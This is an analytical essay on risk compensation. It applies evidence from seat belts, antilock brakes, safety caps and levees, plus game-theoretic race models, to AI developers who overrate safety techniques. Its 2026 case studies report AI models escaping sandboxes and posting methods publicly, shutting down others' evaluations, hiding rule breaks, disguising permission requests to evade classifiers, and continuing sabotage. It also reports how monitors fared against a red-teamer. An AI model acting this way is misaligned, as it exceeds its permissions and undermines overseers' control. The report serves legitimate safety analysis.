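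Other figures are much more favourable to the caps. CDC's *Childhood Poisonings* reports that emergency-room visits involving products covered by the rules fell from 5.7 per 1,000 young children in 1973 to 3.4 in 1978. Visits involving products without caps rose from 1.8 to 1.9. Even if carelessness caused that entire increase, it offset less than a twentieth of the improvement.

In a 1996 study, Gregory Rodgers of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) estimated that the caps had reduced young children's annual deaths from prescription drugs by 45%, saving about 460 lives since 1974, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996). CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* put the total at about 700 lives with aspirin included. The commission adjusted for the general decline in accidental deaths among children and for changes in medicine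 use.

Viscusi tested whether the trend in poisonings changed when the caps arrived, whereas the emergency-room figures only compare two years. Deaths had long been falling, from 456 in 1959 to 57 in 1981, so the caps didn't necessarily cause the fall after 1973. Much of the favourable evidence also comes from the commission responsible for the caps. But with Viscusi's method, anything other than sales that began to raise poisonings around 1972 could look like an effect of the caps. The studies of deaths adjusted for other trends and still found a large benefit, so the caps probably saved lives overall. The lulling effect may have been real but smaller than Viscusi thought.

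### The Munich taxis

Antilock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, which helps the driver steer and usually shortens the stopping distance. Before these brakes became common, an analysis of German accidents predicted that fitting them to every car could prevent 10–15% of severe crashes.

Researchers in Munich tested this by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Random assignment mattered because cautious or reckless drivers may be more likely to buy a car with a new safety feature. German insurers, for instance, found more crashes among cars with antilock brakes, but possibly only because riskier drivers had bought them.

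The two groups of taxi drivers had about the same number of crashes, though the drivers with antilock brakes had fewer of some types and more of others. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* identifies six ways in which drivers had compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating their safety in certain conditions. On snow and ice, for example, the drivers seem to have given up more caution than the brakes justified.

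This is the best evidence that an overrated technique can change behaviour enough to cancel its benefit. But Evans notes in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the crashes the brakes seem to have caused were milder than those they prevented, so the brakes probably reduced harm overall. The trial covered only taxi drivers in one city, whose work gave them unusually frequent practice with the brakes.

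Studies of ordinary drivers gave mixed results. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, estimated that drivers with antilock brakes had about 3% fewer accidents, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 12% fewer to 7% more. It also found that drivers knew little about how the brakes worked. Another study followed the same Washington State drivers for five years from 1992, when airbags were quickly becoming more common. According to Purdue News, the researchers concluded that drivers' response to airbags and antilock brakes was enough to offset their modest benefits.

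An offset can have causes other than bolder driving. In the United States, according to NHTSA, the national road safety agency, an increase in single-car crashes almost completely offset the safety advantage of cars with antilock brakes. But when the agency lent drivers instrumented cars for a month with the brakes and a month without, it found no significant difference in speed, following distance, overtaking or any other measure. The study used only six cars, and a month may be too short for habits to change. Still, drivers may have crashed more because they handled the new brakes badly in emergencies, rather than because they took more risks.

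Antilock brakes became standard on seven General Motors models in 1992, and Evans compared those cars with the 1991 versions. On wet roads, the brakes made drivers about 32% less likely to hit the car in front, but about 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The second effect doesn't require any change in the driver's attitude, because a car that stops more quickly gives the driver behind less time to react.

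### Seat belts

Much of this debate was originally about seat belts. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of the safety rules that the United States introduced for new cars in the 1960s, which covered belts and several other devices. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without the rules. Peltzman compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier trends, and concluded that drivers' responses to the rules had offset almost all of the benefit. His figures suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars while leading to more pedestrian deaths. But this method also counts deaths from any other new danger on the roads as an effect of drivers' responses.

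Researchers can test Peltzman's theory more directly. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die where more drivers wear them. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, looked for this using data on belt use in every US state and the different dates on which states introduced belt laws. They allowed for the possibility that people may be more likely to wear belts where the roads are dangerous.

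Cohen and Einav found that seat belts reduced total deaths, and found no significant support for Peltzman's theory. The reduction was significantly smaller than the government had estimated. Careless driving is one possible reason. Another is that people who start wearing a belt only because of a law may differ from those who already wore one.

Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the finding in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* that the laws reduced deaths among people in cars by 4–6%. They then added 22 years of data and used a newer method that allows a law's effect to differ between states and over time. With these changes, they estimated a 5–9% reduction for laws that let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt. FORRT lists this as a successful replication.

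Direct observation of drivers supports Cohen and Einav. On a test track, drivers chose about the same speed with and without a belt, and field studies found no sign that people drove worse when a law made them wear one. Evans used this evidence to estimate that *f* for seat belts is between −0.1 and 0.2. If drivers judge the effectiveness of belts about correctly, this range implies that ε is at most about 0.1. He thought *f* was more likely to be positive than negative, perhaps because fastening a belt reminds drivers that crashes happen.

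Drivers may respond differently to seat belts and brakes because of what they notice while driving. O'Neill and Williams argue in *Risk homeostasis hypothesis* that people are more likely to adapt to features that change the task of driving and give immediate feedback, such as better brakes, headlights or handling. A driver can feel a car stop sooner, but gets no feedback from an airbag until there is a crash. This explanation fits the results for seat belts and the Munich taxis, but not the Washington study, which found that drivers responded to airbags too.

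### Building behind levees

In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), the geographer Gilbert White argued that levees and dams encouraged people to settle on land that could still flood, and that spending on flood control had therefore reduced losses less than engineers expected.

A levee that reduces the annual chance of a flood from 10% to 2% cuts the risk to each house by 80%. But if people then build five times as many houses behind it, the expected annual damage is the same as before. The levee stops small floods, so the damage comes all at once when the river rises above it, and by then few residents may remember the last flood.

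Some of this building would have happened without the levee. Governments often put levees where towns are already growing, so comparing protected and unprotected land will exaggerate the levee's effect. Residents benefit from living on flat land near a river, and may knowingly accept the remaining risk. As with the 13% rise in the earlier example, higher losses alone don't show that they made a mistake, though a mistake is more likely if they think the levee stops every flood.

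A developer can find it hard to reverse a release, especially if customers have come to depend on the system or anyone can download the model. A town has a similar problem with houses built behind a levee, which it can't easily move. A taxi driver who relies too much on the brakes, however, can go back to driving carefully the next morning.

### From drivers and parents to AI developers

None of these studies measures ε for AI developers, and their estimates are a poor guide to it. Most measured the average behaviour of many people, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI. Those companies may respond differently from one another, and one company's response could matter more than the average.

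The strongest reason to expect AI developers to respond more to safeguards than drivers do to seat belts is that developers respond deliberately. A driver puts on a belt and rarely thinks about it again, but under developers' published frameworks, a safeguard that seems to work is supposed to change the release decision.

Developers may also keep risk more constant than drivers do, because they set limits on it. The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that drivers keep their risk at a constant level, which corresponds to an ε of 1 in the model. The Munich researchers set out to test this theory, called risk homeostasis. O'Neill and Williams reject it because road deaths per head in the United States fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987, and because individual drivers cannot learn the national accident rate and adjust to it. But an AI company can write down a limit, estimate the risk of each new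 model, and keep building until it reaches the limit. The limits in current frameworks are mostly in words rather than numbers, so companies could follow them only approximately, and a company might stay well below its limit for other reasons.

Drivers also get more feedback than AI developers do. Someone who trusts antilock brakes too much on an icy road may learn from a minor crash that they help less than expected. An AI developer learns about everyday failures in the same way, but it may never see a small version of the catastrophe it most wants to prevent. If nothing has gone wrong, it can't easily tell whether the technique works or just hasn't yet faced a serious test, so *p* may stay above *a* for years.

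A careless driver may kill a pedestrian but also risks being injured, whereas an AI developer would bear only a small part of the damage from a global catastrophe. Modeling Cooperation lists such harm to outsiders, the absence of regulation, and competition from rivals as reasons why new technologies are especially susceptible to risk compensation. In the model with one developer, harm to outsiders doesn't change the percentage by which risk rises, but it makes society more likely to lose from the rise.

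Other factors could make the response smaller. Developers may lack the computing power to build a stronger system, or may already be building the strongest one they can. Some employ people whose job is to argue against release, and drivers rarely have an equivalent. Using a safety technique may also remind managers of the danger, as fastening a seat belt may remind a driver.

Measuring ε would be difficult even with full access to a company's records. AI companies release more capable models every few months with or without better safety techniques, so a stronger model released after a new safeguard isn't evidence enough that the safeguard caused the change. A researcher would need to know how the company's estimate of the risk changed and what it would have released without the safeguard. The Munich researchers could use taxis without antilock brakes for comparison, but no one can randomly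 assign safety techniques to enough leading AI companies. Within one company, a researcher might compare projects that received a new monitor early with similar projects that received it late, and see which teams gave their agents more freedom. But that would only measure how individual teams respond, and executives might respond differently when they decide what to release.

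## What competition adds to one developer's mistake

The examples so far have involved one developer that overrates a technique and takes more risk as a result. In practice, several companies build AI systems of similar strength. They read the same research, so an overrated technique is likely to reach all of them. Any one company can then release a system that the others consider too dangerous, and the others may loosen their limits to keep up. A technique's full effect therefore depends on equilibrium risk, the total risk of catastrophe once every developer has adjusted to the others' choices.

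### The most optimistic developer goes first

When any member of a group can take a step that affects everybody, the group will take harmful steps too often, even if every member is well-meaning and unbiased. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). By chance, some members will judge the step too favourably, and only one of them has to act. Auctions have a similar problem, because the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value most. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 and thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't.

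If each of *N* members has a probability *q* of wrongly going ahead, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

Suppose five developers could each release a system with a 5% risk of catastrophe, and each will do so only if it estimates the risk at 1% or less. On a logarithmic scale, their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between 1.8% and 13.6%. To release the system, a developer must underestimate the risk by a factor of at least five, which is an error of 1.61 standard deviations (the natural logarithm of 5). Each developer has about a 5% chance of making an error that large, but the chance that at least one of the five does is 24%. The developers aren't reckless, since their mean estimate is about 8%, which is higher than the real risk.

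Suppose that all five developers adopt a technique that halves every estimate but leaves the real risk unchanged (*p* is 50% and *a* is zero). Each will then release the system if its original estimate was 2% or less.

| Chance that somebody releases | One developer | Five, independent errors | Five, errors correlated at 0.5 | Five, identical errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the technique | 5% | 24% | 18% | 5% |
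| With the technique | 18% | 63% | 45% | 18% |

If developers' errors are independent and later releases add no danger, the technique raises the chance of a catastrophe from 1.2% to 3.1%. Even if the technique really halved the risk, the chance would rise to 1.6%, because the system would still be over the threshold and somebody would be much more likely to release it.

Developers' errors are probably correlated, because developers use many of the same benchmarks and some of the same outside testers, and a model that recognizes tests may mislead them all. In the table, correlation makes it less likely that any developer releases the system, because five developers who make identical errors behave like one. But it also makes it more likely that several release it together, so the average number that do is the same at every correlation, 0.27 without the technique and 0.90 with it. Correlation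 therefore helps if the first release does most of the harm, as when anyone can download the model, but it helps much less if each company's system could cause a catastrophe of its own.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each member of the group should assume it is the most optimistic one when judging the step, much as a careful bidder bids below its own estimate. In the example, all five developers would have to lower their threshold from 1% to 0.5% to bring the chance of a release back to 5%, the same as for a single developer. If they all used a technique that halved their estimates, this would exactly cancel the correction, and the chance would return to 24%.

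They also consider having those who could act decide by majority vote. If their errors were independent, this would reduce the 24% to about 0.1% and the 63% to about 4%. But a vote doesn't correct errors that all the voters share. If the technique made every estimate 90% lower, a majority would approve the release 90% of the time, compared with 76% for a single developer. Voting would make the mistake more likely in that case because it removes the chance errors towards caution that might have led a single developer to reject the release.

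Having several developers also protects against too much caution. If the system's real risk were 0.2%, each developer would wrongly hold it back 5% of the time, but all five would do so less than once in a million times if their errors were independent. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that people who defied their peers have often brought about progress, but suspect that these successes are easier to remember than the failures. When a catastrophe would be irreversible, wrongly releasing a system is much worse than wrongly holding one back, because a developer can release a safe system later.

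### Rivals match each other

In the example, the developers with higher estimates hold back even after a rival has released, but in a race they may not. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) starts from the atomic bomb projects of 1942, when physicists in the United States and Germany worried that an explosion might set off a chain reaction that destroyed life on Earth. In the paper's model, players develop the same risky technology and then compete with it. Each player chooses *x*, which for AI is how much the system is allowed to do on its own.

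A higher *x* makes a player's system stronger. But there is a critical level, unknown to the players, and if any player reaches it, a catastrophe costs every player 1. The risk therefore depends only on the highest *x*. If there is no catastrophe, one player wins a prize π, and player *i*'s chance of winning is

*x*ᵢ^α / (the sum of *x*^α over all players)

The contest parameter α sets how much a stronger system improves a developer's chance of winning. When α is close to zero, the winner is almost random, and when α is very large, the developer with the strongest system almost always wins.

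A player whose *x* is below a rival's can raise it without adding to the risk, and doing so improves its chance of winning. All players therefore choose the same *x* in any equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that no player would want to change alone. The player who values the prize most determines how low that common level can be.

Take two players, a prize of 1, α = 1.2, and a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*hx*), where *h* is how dangerous the technology is. If the players are level and one raises *x* by 1%, its chance of winning rises by 0.3 percentage points. The chance of catastrophe, if none has happened at the current level, rises by *hx* percentage points. A catastrophe would cost the player 1.5, which is the direct harm of 1 plus an even chance of the prize. The player has no reason to go further once

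1.5 × *hx* = 0.3, so *hx* = 0.2

and the risk is then 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%.

This is the safest equilibrium. There are riskier ones, because a player that becomes more careful alone loses ground without making anyone safer. A prize of 1 also describes quite reckless players, who would be indifferent between the status quo and a coin toss between winning and catastrophe. A smaller prize lowers the risk but doesn't guarantee safety. Polborn also works through a version in which risk rises in a straight line with *x*, and his formula for it gives a risk of 7% when α is 3 and 42% when α is 30, even with a prize of 0.1. Similarly, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

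The 18% doesn't depend on *h*. If the technology becomes half as dangerous, the players double *x*, and the risk is the same as before. So even a technique that works exactly as they believe leads them to build stronger systems without making anyone safer.

Polborn's players know how the risk rises with *x*. The following is an application of his model to players who are wrong about *h*, which he doesn't consider. They choose *x* so that the danger they perceive comes to 0.2, and the real value is

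*hx* = 0.2 × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *p*)

If a technique reduces *h* by 20% but both players believe it reduces *h* by 50%, they double *x*. The real value of *hx* is then 0.32, and the risk is 27%. The risk would have stayed at 18% if they had judged the technique correctly, and fallen to 15% if they had ignored it. This is the one-developer formula with a capability response (ε) of exactly 1, so any overrating raises the risk.

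The risk is again 27% if only one player is mistaken. Suppose the other player knows that the technique removes just 20%. Its rival's *x* already sets the risk, so it gains nothing by staying at a lower level, and it matches the rival. Better information therefore helps only if it reaches the most optimistic company or changes the rules for everybody.

Polborn finds that, unless the players value the prize very highly, adding competitors beyond two doesn't increase the risk and often reduces it, because a small advantage is less likely to beat several rivals. With the same values as before, the risk is 18% with two players and 15% with five. Differences in belief can reverse this. Suppose each player's estimate of *h* has an independent error of the same kind as in the five-developer example. The most optimistic estimate is then on average 0.56 standard deviations too low with two players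 and 1.16 too low with five. With errors of that size, the risk is 30% with two players and 40% with five. This calculation assumes that players don't revise their estimates after seeing what rivals do. If they took a rival's caution as evidence of danger, the most optimistic player's error would be smaller.

### When rivals have no room to respond

Robert Trager's group described the same loss of safety gains a few years earlier. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* introduces the group's model with a scenario in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company about it, yet several years later the systems in use are as risky as before. In the model, each level of performance has a maximum level of safety. A safety breakthrough raises that maximum, and companies then give up some or all of the extra safety for performance, because if they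 don't, a rival will. Modeling Cooperation compares the companies to investors who accept more risk for a higher return.

Once the companies reach the performance boundary, they stop responding, and every further real safety gain lowers the risk. Adding a limit on *x* to Polborn's model can show how much this matters. The table uses a limit 50% above the players' starting level and a starting risk of 18%.

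| Danger really removed | Danger that players believe it removes | Risk without a limit on *x* | Risk with the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| 20% | 50% | 27% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 18% | 14% |
| 50% | 90% | 63% | 14% |
| 75% | 75% | 18% | 7% |

A correctly judged technique starts to lower the risk here only after it has removed a third of the danger, which is when the players reach the limit. Once they are at the limit, misjudging the technique does no further harm, so the technique that removes 50% of the danger leaves a risk of 14% whether they believe it removes 50% or 90%.

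A correctly judged improvement raises total risk only if companies respond by increasing performance by a larger percentage than the danger falls. Modeling Cooperation thinks this is very unlikely because the improvement would have to work at every level of performance, and performance would have to determine the winner of the contest in one particular mathematical way.

An overrated technique can raise the risk under much weaker assumptions. Companies only have to believe that it works at every level of performance, and a modest response is enough, so the contest doesn't need a special form. If a technique removes 20% of the danger and seems to remove 50%, total risk rises whenever ε is above 0.32. If it removes nothing, any response raises the risk. The mistake must still be substantial, and companies must have room to respond. A company has that room if it is holding a model back, as OpenAI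 did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

Rivals don't always follow the leader either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned to minimize its risks. If the rivalry is moderate or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. So if a leading country deployed AI because it overrated a safety technique, a much weaker rival would be less likely to follow than a rival close behind.

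### Races without a mistake

Competition can make developers take great risks even if they know exactly how large the risks are. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while they race to build AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. When there are enough firms, all of them keep racing even though success has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The firms believe that being first is enormously valuable, but the result doesn't depend on them underestimating the danger.

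In that model, more firms make the race riskier, contrary to Polborn's earlier result. The firms share a fixed pool of resources and put more of it into speed as their number grows. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also found that each company races harder when it has more competitors. Whether extra competitors add to the risk seems to depend on such details of the model, so it would be unwise to base policy on either answer.

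In the 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to more caution can lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, also from 2026, rivals only partly match the slowdown, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every company. By the same reasoning, a firm that speeds up because it overrates a safety technique should make its rivals speed up too, though perhaps by less.

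*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold advances at a steady rate. There is no risk until the more capable firm passes the threshold. After that, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits, and the hazard stays the same or rises as the leader moves further past the threshold. Both firms know the hazard and the position of the threshold. They can race, or pace themselves so that neither passes the threshold. When the hazard is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels either can be an equilibrium, and at high levels only pacing is.

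A technique that makes the hazard look smaller can therefore lead firms to stop holding back. To illustrate this in the model with invented numbers, suppose the hazard is the same everywhere beyond the threshold, and profits grow by 4% a year if both firms race and 2% if both keep pace with safety. Both firms will then prefer racing together if they estimate the hazard at below 2% a year. If the real hazard is 3% and a worthless technique makes it look like 1.5%, they will prefer to race, and the risk over ten years rises from zero to 26%. If the technique really halved the hazard, they would still race, and the risk would be 14%. Modeling Cooperation thinks such cases, in which even a correctly judged improvement raises total risk, are unlikely.

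But Fudenberg and Koh also found that faster safety progress favours pacing, because the firms give up less growth when they wait for it. If safety advanced at 70% of the firms' top speed instead of 50%, racing would add only 1.2 percentage points of growth a year, and a perceived hazard of 1.5% would be enough to deter it. A technique that speeds up future safety research could therefore help keep firms pacing even if people overrate it. If the firms were also wrong about where the threshold is, though, they could pace themselves along a line that they believe is safe but that lies beyond the real threshold. With a constant hazard, they would then run the same 26% risk as if they had raced.

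*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), does include a mistaken belief, but about the rival. It models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Here the hazard comes from developing the technology, and both firms know how it rises with the technology's scale. If they observe each other perfectly, they never go further than a firm would if it always wrongly believed its rival was about to stop.

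That limit moves outwards when the hazard is lower. In one of the paper's examples the hazard grows exponentially, and with the parameter values from its graphs, firms that go to the limit have a 78% chance of disaster. If a technique really halves the hazard at every scale and the firms know it, they go further and the chance rises to 83%, because they stop at the same level of hazard but take longer to reach it. If the technique does nothing and the firms believe it halves the hazard, the chance is 97%. Most of the danger in this example comes from the race itself, and the mistake adds to it. Fudenberg and Koh chose those values to illustrate the mathematics, so only the direction and relative size of the changes are informative.

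How much risk a mistake adds depends on how fast firms were already developing AI. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of AI capabilities to give safety research time to catch up, and other heads of AI companies voiced support. An overrated technique would add much more risk if firms had actually slowed down than if they were already racing at full speed.

### An experiment with 338 players

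These models assume that developers weigh risks and rewards consistently. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race between pairs of participants recruited online. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and also earned more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

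The winner, or both players in a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The incentives resembled those in Polborn's model, because a small lead was worth a lot. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe each earn 59 points. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points, even in the 90% group. If both always choose Unsafe in that group, each can expect about 7.

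People did not play significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, though the researchers had predicted they would. Players often chose Unsafe even in the 90% group. Their attitudes to risk, which the researchers measured separately, didn't predict their choices.

The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's previous choice. For a player who was level with the rival and had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in that round. This fits the idea that developers match each other. Players matched Unsafe choices even though doing so increased their own chance of a setback. In Polborn's model, a player loses less by matching, because the most reckless player has already set everyone's risk.

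The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, the estimates pointed slightly the other way. The researchers hadn't planned any of these analyses in advance, and they warn that the associations may not be causal. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much competition added.

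The result on risk levels counts somewhat against the argument about overrated techniques. If people hardly react when the maximum risk falls from 90% to 60%, they may not react much when a technique makes a system look safer by a similar amount. But both levels were high, and company executives study a risk for longer than players in an online game. The players also saw their risk on the screen, and each player's choices endangered only that player. To test the effect of an overrated safeguard, researchers would have to show some players a risk lower than the real one, and make a setback take away both players' winnings.

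## Cases where safety evidence was the ground for giving AI systems more autonomy

Anthropic and OpenAI have described several decisions from 2026 in enough detail to compare them with the models and experiments. For each decision, we need to know whether the company credited a safety technique or test result, whether it then allowed more capability or autonomy, and whether later evidence showed that it had overrated the technique. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which may have missed some mistakes or chosen not to publish them.

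### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model in April. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, for cyber defence. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic wrote that by essentially every available measure it was the best-aligned model the company had trained, but that it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

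Anthropic explained this by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and the guide can take them to more dangerous places, which can add more danger than the guide's extra care removes.

In the comparison, though, the guide gets the harder climbs through skill, whereas risk compensation requires the care, or a belief in it, to lead to more risk. Anthropic's account of its own behaviour is better evidence of risk compensation. Its staff had seen "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment" from Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says they "accordingly" came to use it broadly, often with more permissions and less frequent human involvement than they had given earlier models. The company therefore allowed more autonomy because of a safety result,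 but alignment explains only part of the change, since reliability also makes a model more useful.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and the limits of its safeguards when it did this. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the system card, it judged the risk from the model's misaligned actions to be very low, but higher than for previous models. It analysed six routes by which such actions could lead to serious harm, such as the model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to an outside server. It listed 21 factors that make these routes less likely, and rated 11 as moderate, 10 as weak and none as strong. Anthropic would probably have given higher ratings if it had been exaggerating its safeguards.

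Behaviour related to deception had fallen by more than half compared with the model's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. If all misaligned behaviour had halved, total risk could have risen only if the model's opportunities to do harm, multiplied by the harm from each failure, had more than doubled. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the increase came from more opportunities and how much from greater harm per failure. Some of it would have happened regardless of how aligned people thought the model was, because a model that is better at hacking can do more damage when it misbehaves. Nobody can therefore calculate the capability response (ε) from this case.

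*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) objects that a guide's clients choose to climb, and says the public is more like the passengers on a plane, with AI as the engine and, to some extent, the plane itself. This objection doesn't change Anthropic's arithmetic, since skill can still outweigh care. But it is relevant to the dangerous valley, because most of the people a serious failure would harm had no say in how much autonomy the model received.

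Anthropic saw the risk much less clearly in February. Before staff could use the first version of the model as an agent, the company held it back for a 24-hour review, which it had never done before. A team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, including an automated audit, a replay of a week of real requests to internal coding agents, and attempts to get the model to steal its own weights. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

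Staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions. A tester asked one version to escape from a secured computer and send a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. When a researcher asked another version to end one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's. In rare cases, an early version broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. The review had missed the worst behaviour partly because it was rare and tended to appear in long sessions, which the automated audit could not imitate well.

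Anthropic had therefore overrated its evidence when it gave the model wide access. But the review probably didn't cause the company to give that access. Anthropic used to let staff use a new model as soon as routine tests during training looked good enough, so without the review they would presumably have started a day sooner. A better review might have delayed them longer.

The mistake was fairly easy to correct. Anthropic changed the model's training several times and has not seen the same kinds of severe misbehaviour in the final version, though it still takes reckless shortcuts when less is at stake. The improvement in everyday behaviour seems real. The outside commentator thezvi agreed in *Claude Mythos* that the model looked highly aligned for practical purposes, and Anthropic later reported a similar profile for Claude Opus 4.8. However, when testers placed Mythos Preview in the middle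 of an act of sabotage, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This is only weak evidence that the company had overrated Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as saying its arguments "likely still support" the "very low" rating. When Anthropic released its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it attributed the change to increased uncertainty.

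### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI had a similar surprise with an internal model that can work alone for very long periods and disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company gave staff limited, monitored access to the model, then paused access because the model behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed. OpenAI described the episode in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026).

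In one case, a model was working on a public benchmark inside a sandbox, an environment meant to block outside access. It was told to post results only to OpenAI's internal chat, but the benchmark's rules asked participants to post on GitHub, a public site. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness and then posted on GitHub. The sandbox had looked more effective than it was because no earlier model had tried hard enough to get out. Its actual risk reduction (*a*) fell when a more persistent model arrived, even though the sandbox had not changed. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but several other participants had already seen the method and used it.

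OpenAI responded by building new tests from the failures and training the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that each look harmless can add up to something unacceptable. The monitor can pause the session until the user has looked at it. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged all those they missed to be low severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

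In this case, OpenAI gave a safety technique as its reason for restoring autonomy. It is too early to tell whether OpenAI overrated the technique. Several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It also found that models that improved on the tests built from real incidents behaved more safely in actual use, which suggests that the work did more than fix the known cases.

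The replay is weaker evidence, because it used the same kinds of failure that had shaped the safeguards. OpenAI also notes that the model didn't always attempt the same misaligned action again, partly because of randomness. The company doesn't say how many sessions the clean record is based on. If staff had run 300 sessions without a serious failure, for example, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence).

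Luck may also partly explain the low severity of the missed actions. In one, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. The damage would have been limited to that machine, so the low severity rating may still be fair.

OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious, and has since adjusted them to interrupt users less often. It says it is doing this without weakening them. Fewer false alarms would be an improvement, but a company that has gone several weeks without a serious incident could also relax its monitor too far, and its record would look just as good at first.

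### Automatic checks in place of human approval

An agent that must ask a person before each sensitive action can't work alone for long. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an "auto mode" in which models called classifiers judge whether actions are acceptable, so the agent can work for much longer without anybody watching.

Anthropic told the partners using Mythos Preview that auto mode seemed to reduce the risk of reckless actions substantially but would not eliminate it. It urged them not to use the model for work where such actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse. Auto mode blocked an early version of Mythos Preview that sought more permissions, and blocked it again when the model tried to disguise the request. But early versions also got past earlier forms of these protections while pursuing harmless goals.

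Anthropic relied on either a sandbox or auto-mode classifiers for the most autonomous work inside the company. It had not evaluated either against the six routes to serious harm. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of the two, and expected these safeguards to make success on those routes only slightly less likely.

So perceived risk reduction (*p*) was low in the risk assessment, but the model had the autonomy anyway. That doesn't fit the claim about overrated techniques very well. The staff who used auto mode every day may have trusted it more than the people who wrote the assessment did. Or the company may have decided that the model was unlikely to attempt anything serious, and that other protections would catch it if it did.

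One of those other protections is a monitor that reads transcripts of the agents' work afterwards. Anthropic tested it much more thoroughly, partly by having a METR staff member attack it for three weeks. The table shows either the share of bad transcripts that the monitor flagged or the share of attack strategies that mostly failed to get past it. The later version of the monitor reasons in writing before giving its verdict, which the early version did not do.

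| Test | Early version | Later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Real transcripts of reckless behaviour or security risks | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| The METR tester's medium-effort strategies | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
| The METR tester's best strategy | about 0% | about 0% |
| A hard benchmark for monitors | 90% | 87% |
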